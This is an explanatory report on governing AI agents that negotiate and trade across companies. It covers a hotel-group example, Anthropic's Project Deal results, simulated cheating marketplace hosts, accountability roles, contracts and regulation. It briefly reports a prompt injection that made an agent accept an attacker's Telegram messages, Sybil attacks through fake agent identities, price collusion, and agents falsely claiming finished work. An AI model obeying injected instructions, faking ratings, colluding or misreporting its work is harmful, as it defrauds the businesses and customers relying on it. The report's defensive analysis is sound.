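If the seller is another company on a marketplace, the hotel group can stop its own agent but can't cancel the sale on its own. The seller may already have reserved the servers or booked a carrier. If the marketplace allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a manager who notices in time loses nothing. If it charges a 15% fee after that, the mistake costs $2,400. Without either rule, the group has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The seller would have a strong argument, because it couldn't see the lower limit and the group could have had its agent check again.

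Agents from separate companies can also interpret the same order differently. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an order form lists coffee, a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. A structured handoff doesn't catch the mismatch, because every field contains a valid entry. The companies have to agree on units and date formats beforehand.

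On the open web, the hotel group's agent might choose a seller because of excellent ratings that all come from false identities created by the seller's agent. This is called a Sybil attack. The number of agents in a network is a poor guide to how many people are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

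If the servers never arrive, the group can stop its agent and ask its payment provider for a refund, but it may never learn who ran the other agent. The group therefore needs to protect itself before the purchase, for example by letting its agent buy only from approved sellers or by having a payment service hold the money until delivery.

### When a customer or supplier starts using an agent

A company can move into another tier without changing anything itself when a customer sends a personal agent or a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails. Under Reid and colleagues' definitions, the two sides share rules if customers have logged in and the company can rely on them to follow its terms of use. If anyone can use the service anonymously, the company operates in an open environment.

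Agents from the software firm Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within set limits, while people still negotiate for the suppliers. A supplier could soon introduce its own agent, and the two agents could then exchange offers without anyone reading them, even if Walmart changed nothing.

Agents may also use a service in ways its designers didn't expect. Suppose the hotel group lets its chat agent offer hesitant guests up to 10% off. A person might ask once or twice, but a guest's agent could open 50 chats, give a different reason in each and book at the lowest price. If many guests used such agents, the full 10% discount would become standard.

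An agent can also stop following the agreed rules partway through a task. The security firm Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent add a new chat connection and accept messages through it from an attacker's Telegram bot. A company can reduce this risk by letting its agents connect only to services on an approved list.

Companies can't count on other people to disclose their agents. Reid and colleagues point out that disclosure is unenforceable, and that agents increasingly pass the tests websites use to recognise people. The hotel group can require suppliers to give notice before they use an agent, and it can test its own service with agents as customers. It should assume that some of its anonymous users are already agents.

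### Agents that traded for 69 people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents bought and sold real goods without consulting the people they represented. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated over Slack and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Participants generally rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

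Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but employees exchanged goods from only one run. In two of the runs, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

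Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that in Project Swap, Anthropic's more controlled follow-up, the choice of model also mattered more than the instructions.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Haiku's deals received an average rating of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

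A company that waits for complaints would therefore miss this kind of loss. If the hotel group's agent regularly pays 10% too much, its managers will see only completed orders at plausible prices. They could compare a sample of those prices with other sellers' quotes, or have another model repeat some of the negotiations in a simulation.

The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive, so price differences between companies' agents could be larger or smaller than in the experiment. Anthropic also governed all the agents, though they represented people with different interests, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can resolve disputes between separate organisations. Anthropic doesn't think real deployments should leave people out as this experiment did.

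### When the owner of the platform cheats

A marketplace can settle disputes between companies only if the companies can trust the organisation that runs it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined this problem in November 2026, in the last of four studies that together comprised 79 runs of their simulated town. The earlier studies compared blocking crimes with punishing them and tested whether better evidence made punishment work.

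In one of those studies, agents could report crimes from anywhere in the town. When the researchers set the chance of proof at rates from Australian crime statistics, 42% of reports succeeded. With a signed record of every action, 92% did, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154. The instructions in those runs also told agents that any reported crime would be proved, so this warning may have caused some of the difference. Agents reported only about a third of crimes in either case, and offenders committed further crimes against agents that had reported them.

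For the final study, the researchers divided ten agents among three organisations. In half the runs, one organisation hosted the platform, decided which actions to block, kept the only log and judged complaints. In the other half, each organisation checked a shared record for itself. An action took effect only if the other two organisations' software accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if organisations other than the accused agent's could confirm the crime.

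| Arrangement (five runs each) | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | None made |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | None made |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and accused innocent agents of other organisations. It rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents. The agents of the other two organisations kept complaining although none of their complaints had succeeded, filing 3 on the first day and 24 on the second. No agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. A company that uses a marketplace should therefore have a person check the outcomes of its complaints, since its agents may not notice a pattern.

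The researchers designed the shared-record system they tested, so they had an interest in the result. They used one model from the Grok family, worked only in a simulation and scripted the cheating. The agents had no way to attack the record-keeping system. The researchers acknowledge that the zeros for the shared record followed from its rules, so the study demonstrates the design more than it tests it.

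Each action in the study needed the other organisations' acceptance, so each of them had a veto. The study did not include a cheating organisation that used its veto to block legitimate actions, as a real competitor might do to delay an order. An honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record did, so companies that trust their marketplace may not need a shared record for every action. They can still keep their own signed copies of orders in case that trust proves mistaken.

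### A named owner for each agent and each process

In the simulation, punishing the agent that committed most of the crimes didn't stop it. Penalties therefore have to fall on the organisations that run agents, because organisations can lose money and change how they work. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability within a company in advance, because some failures have no single agent or step at fault. Someone should be answerable for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on it.

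The owner of a business process and the owner of the agent may be different people. The hotel group could make its head of purchasing the owner of the buying process and an IT manager the owner of the agent. After the $16,000 order, the head of purchasing would deal with the seller and decide whether to keep the servers, while the IT manager would find out why the agent had used an old limit. If the group had named only one of them, it might have lacked someone with clear authority to negotiate a cancellation or left the fault in the agent unfixed.

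A process owner is especially useful when several agents contribute to a bad result. Suppose one agent forecasts demand, another chooses the seller and a third places the order. Each makes a reasonable decision, but together they buy twice as many servers as the group needs. The owners of the three agents could each say that their agent worked correctly, but the head of purchasing, as process owner, would still have to answer for the order. This is fair only if the head of purchasing has the authority to stop the agents and change their limits.

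A company may also rent an agent from a vendor. Reid and colleagues treat this as a single agent that the company and the vendor deploy together, so renting doesn't by itself move the company into another tier. The contract should specify who keeps the records, who can stop the agent, how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model and who pays for mistakes. Otherwise the hotel group might have to compensate a guest without being able to find out what went wrong.

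### Contracts and records between companies

When companies let their agents trade with each other, they need to agree on more than the price and delivery date. Reid and colleagues suggest several terms for such agreements:

- a common meaning for words such as "delivery" and "authorise payment"
- standards of conduct, for example against an agent saying that it has finished a job when it hasn't
- a period for cancelling large commitments, and a procedure for disputes
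- a duty to report incidents, and a joint plan for responding to data leaks
- joint tests of the agents before and during use

These duties have to apply to everyone, because a company may profit from some failures, such as price collusion between its agent and a competitor's. The companies can also require both agents to state the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes binding. In the coffee order, a program comparing "18 bags, 7 March" with "18 crates, 3 July" would have found the misunderstanding.

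During a cancellation period, the seller has to hold stock that the buyer may not take. The hotel group and its suppliers could allow cancellation only for orders above $5,000, so that small purchases go through immediately. If the buyer's agent reveals that the group would have paid $19,000, the seller can use this in the next negotiation even if the deal is cancelled. It is safer to withhold such information from the agent unless it needs it, and to have software check what the agent sends.

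In a dispute, each company's log covers only its own side. To combine the logs, the companies need a common number for each transaction and a reliable way to tell which company each agent belongs to. Each company can also sign its records cryptographically, so that others can detect later changes. A signature commits the company to its account, although, as Reid and colleagues note, it doesn't prove that an action happened. If the two accounts of the server purchase differ, an investigator can start with the entries that don't match.

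On a marketplace, the operator can check each company and give its agents identities. On the open web, suitable technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities for agents. Payment firms have begun to fill part of this gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the seller and the banks on both sides see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This helps them trace the payment, but it doesn't show whether the agent bought what its user wanted.

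### Laws and official guidance

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Companies that use agents still have to follow ordinary contract and consumer law. But Reid and colleagues write that many legal regimes rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how these apply to agents' conduct.

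The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. The main duties apply to high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. For these uses, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A company whose agent only buys servers would normally not have these duties. The Act as adopted has no separate rules for agents that interact. It set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system.

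Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, covers both agents that a company builds and agents it buys. It advises companies to assess risk based on what an agent can do, whether its actions are reversible and how autonomous it is, and to limit its possible impact early. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance also published guidance in 2026, titled Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services.

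Reid and colleagues list both documents as guidance on single agents. A company still needs such guidance when it connects agents, because a fault in one can spread to the others. Reid and colleagues' report covers interacting agents, including agents from different companies, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to any action. A company can make some of the report's advice binding by writing it into contracts. It could also require suppliers to meet the AIUC-1 standard, which mandates logging the whole chain of agents' actions.

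### What organisations say they do

In their December 2026 paper *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi analysed reports from 31 organisations. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 16 explained how they include agents in risk management throughout a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system. Even a very small firm can do this; one assesses what each AI tool can reach and what it could do without human action.

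These organisations may not be typical, because they submitted their reports under a voluntary framework, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, and organisations with weak controls have less reason to take part. But some may carry out assessments they didn't describe. The current version of the framework, launched on 28 May, is meant to bring in more small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026), which could make later results more representative.

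Even the eight assessments of whole systems may leave out other companies' agents. They include the systems an agent connects to, but Russo and Choi don't say whether the organisations considered that a customer or supplier might be using an agent. The hotel group could cover outside agents in its own assessment by listing every place where an outsider can send its agents a message, order or file, and naming an employee who can close each one.
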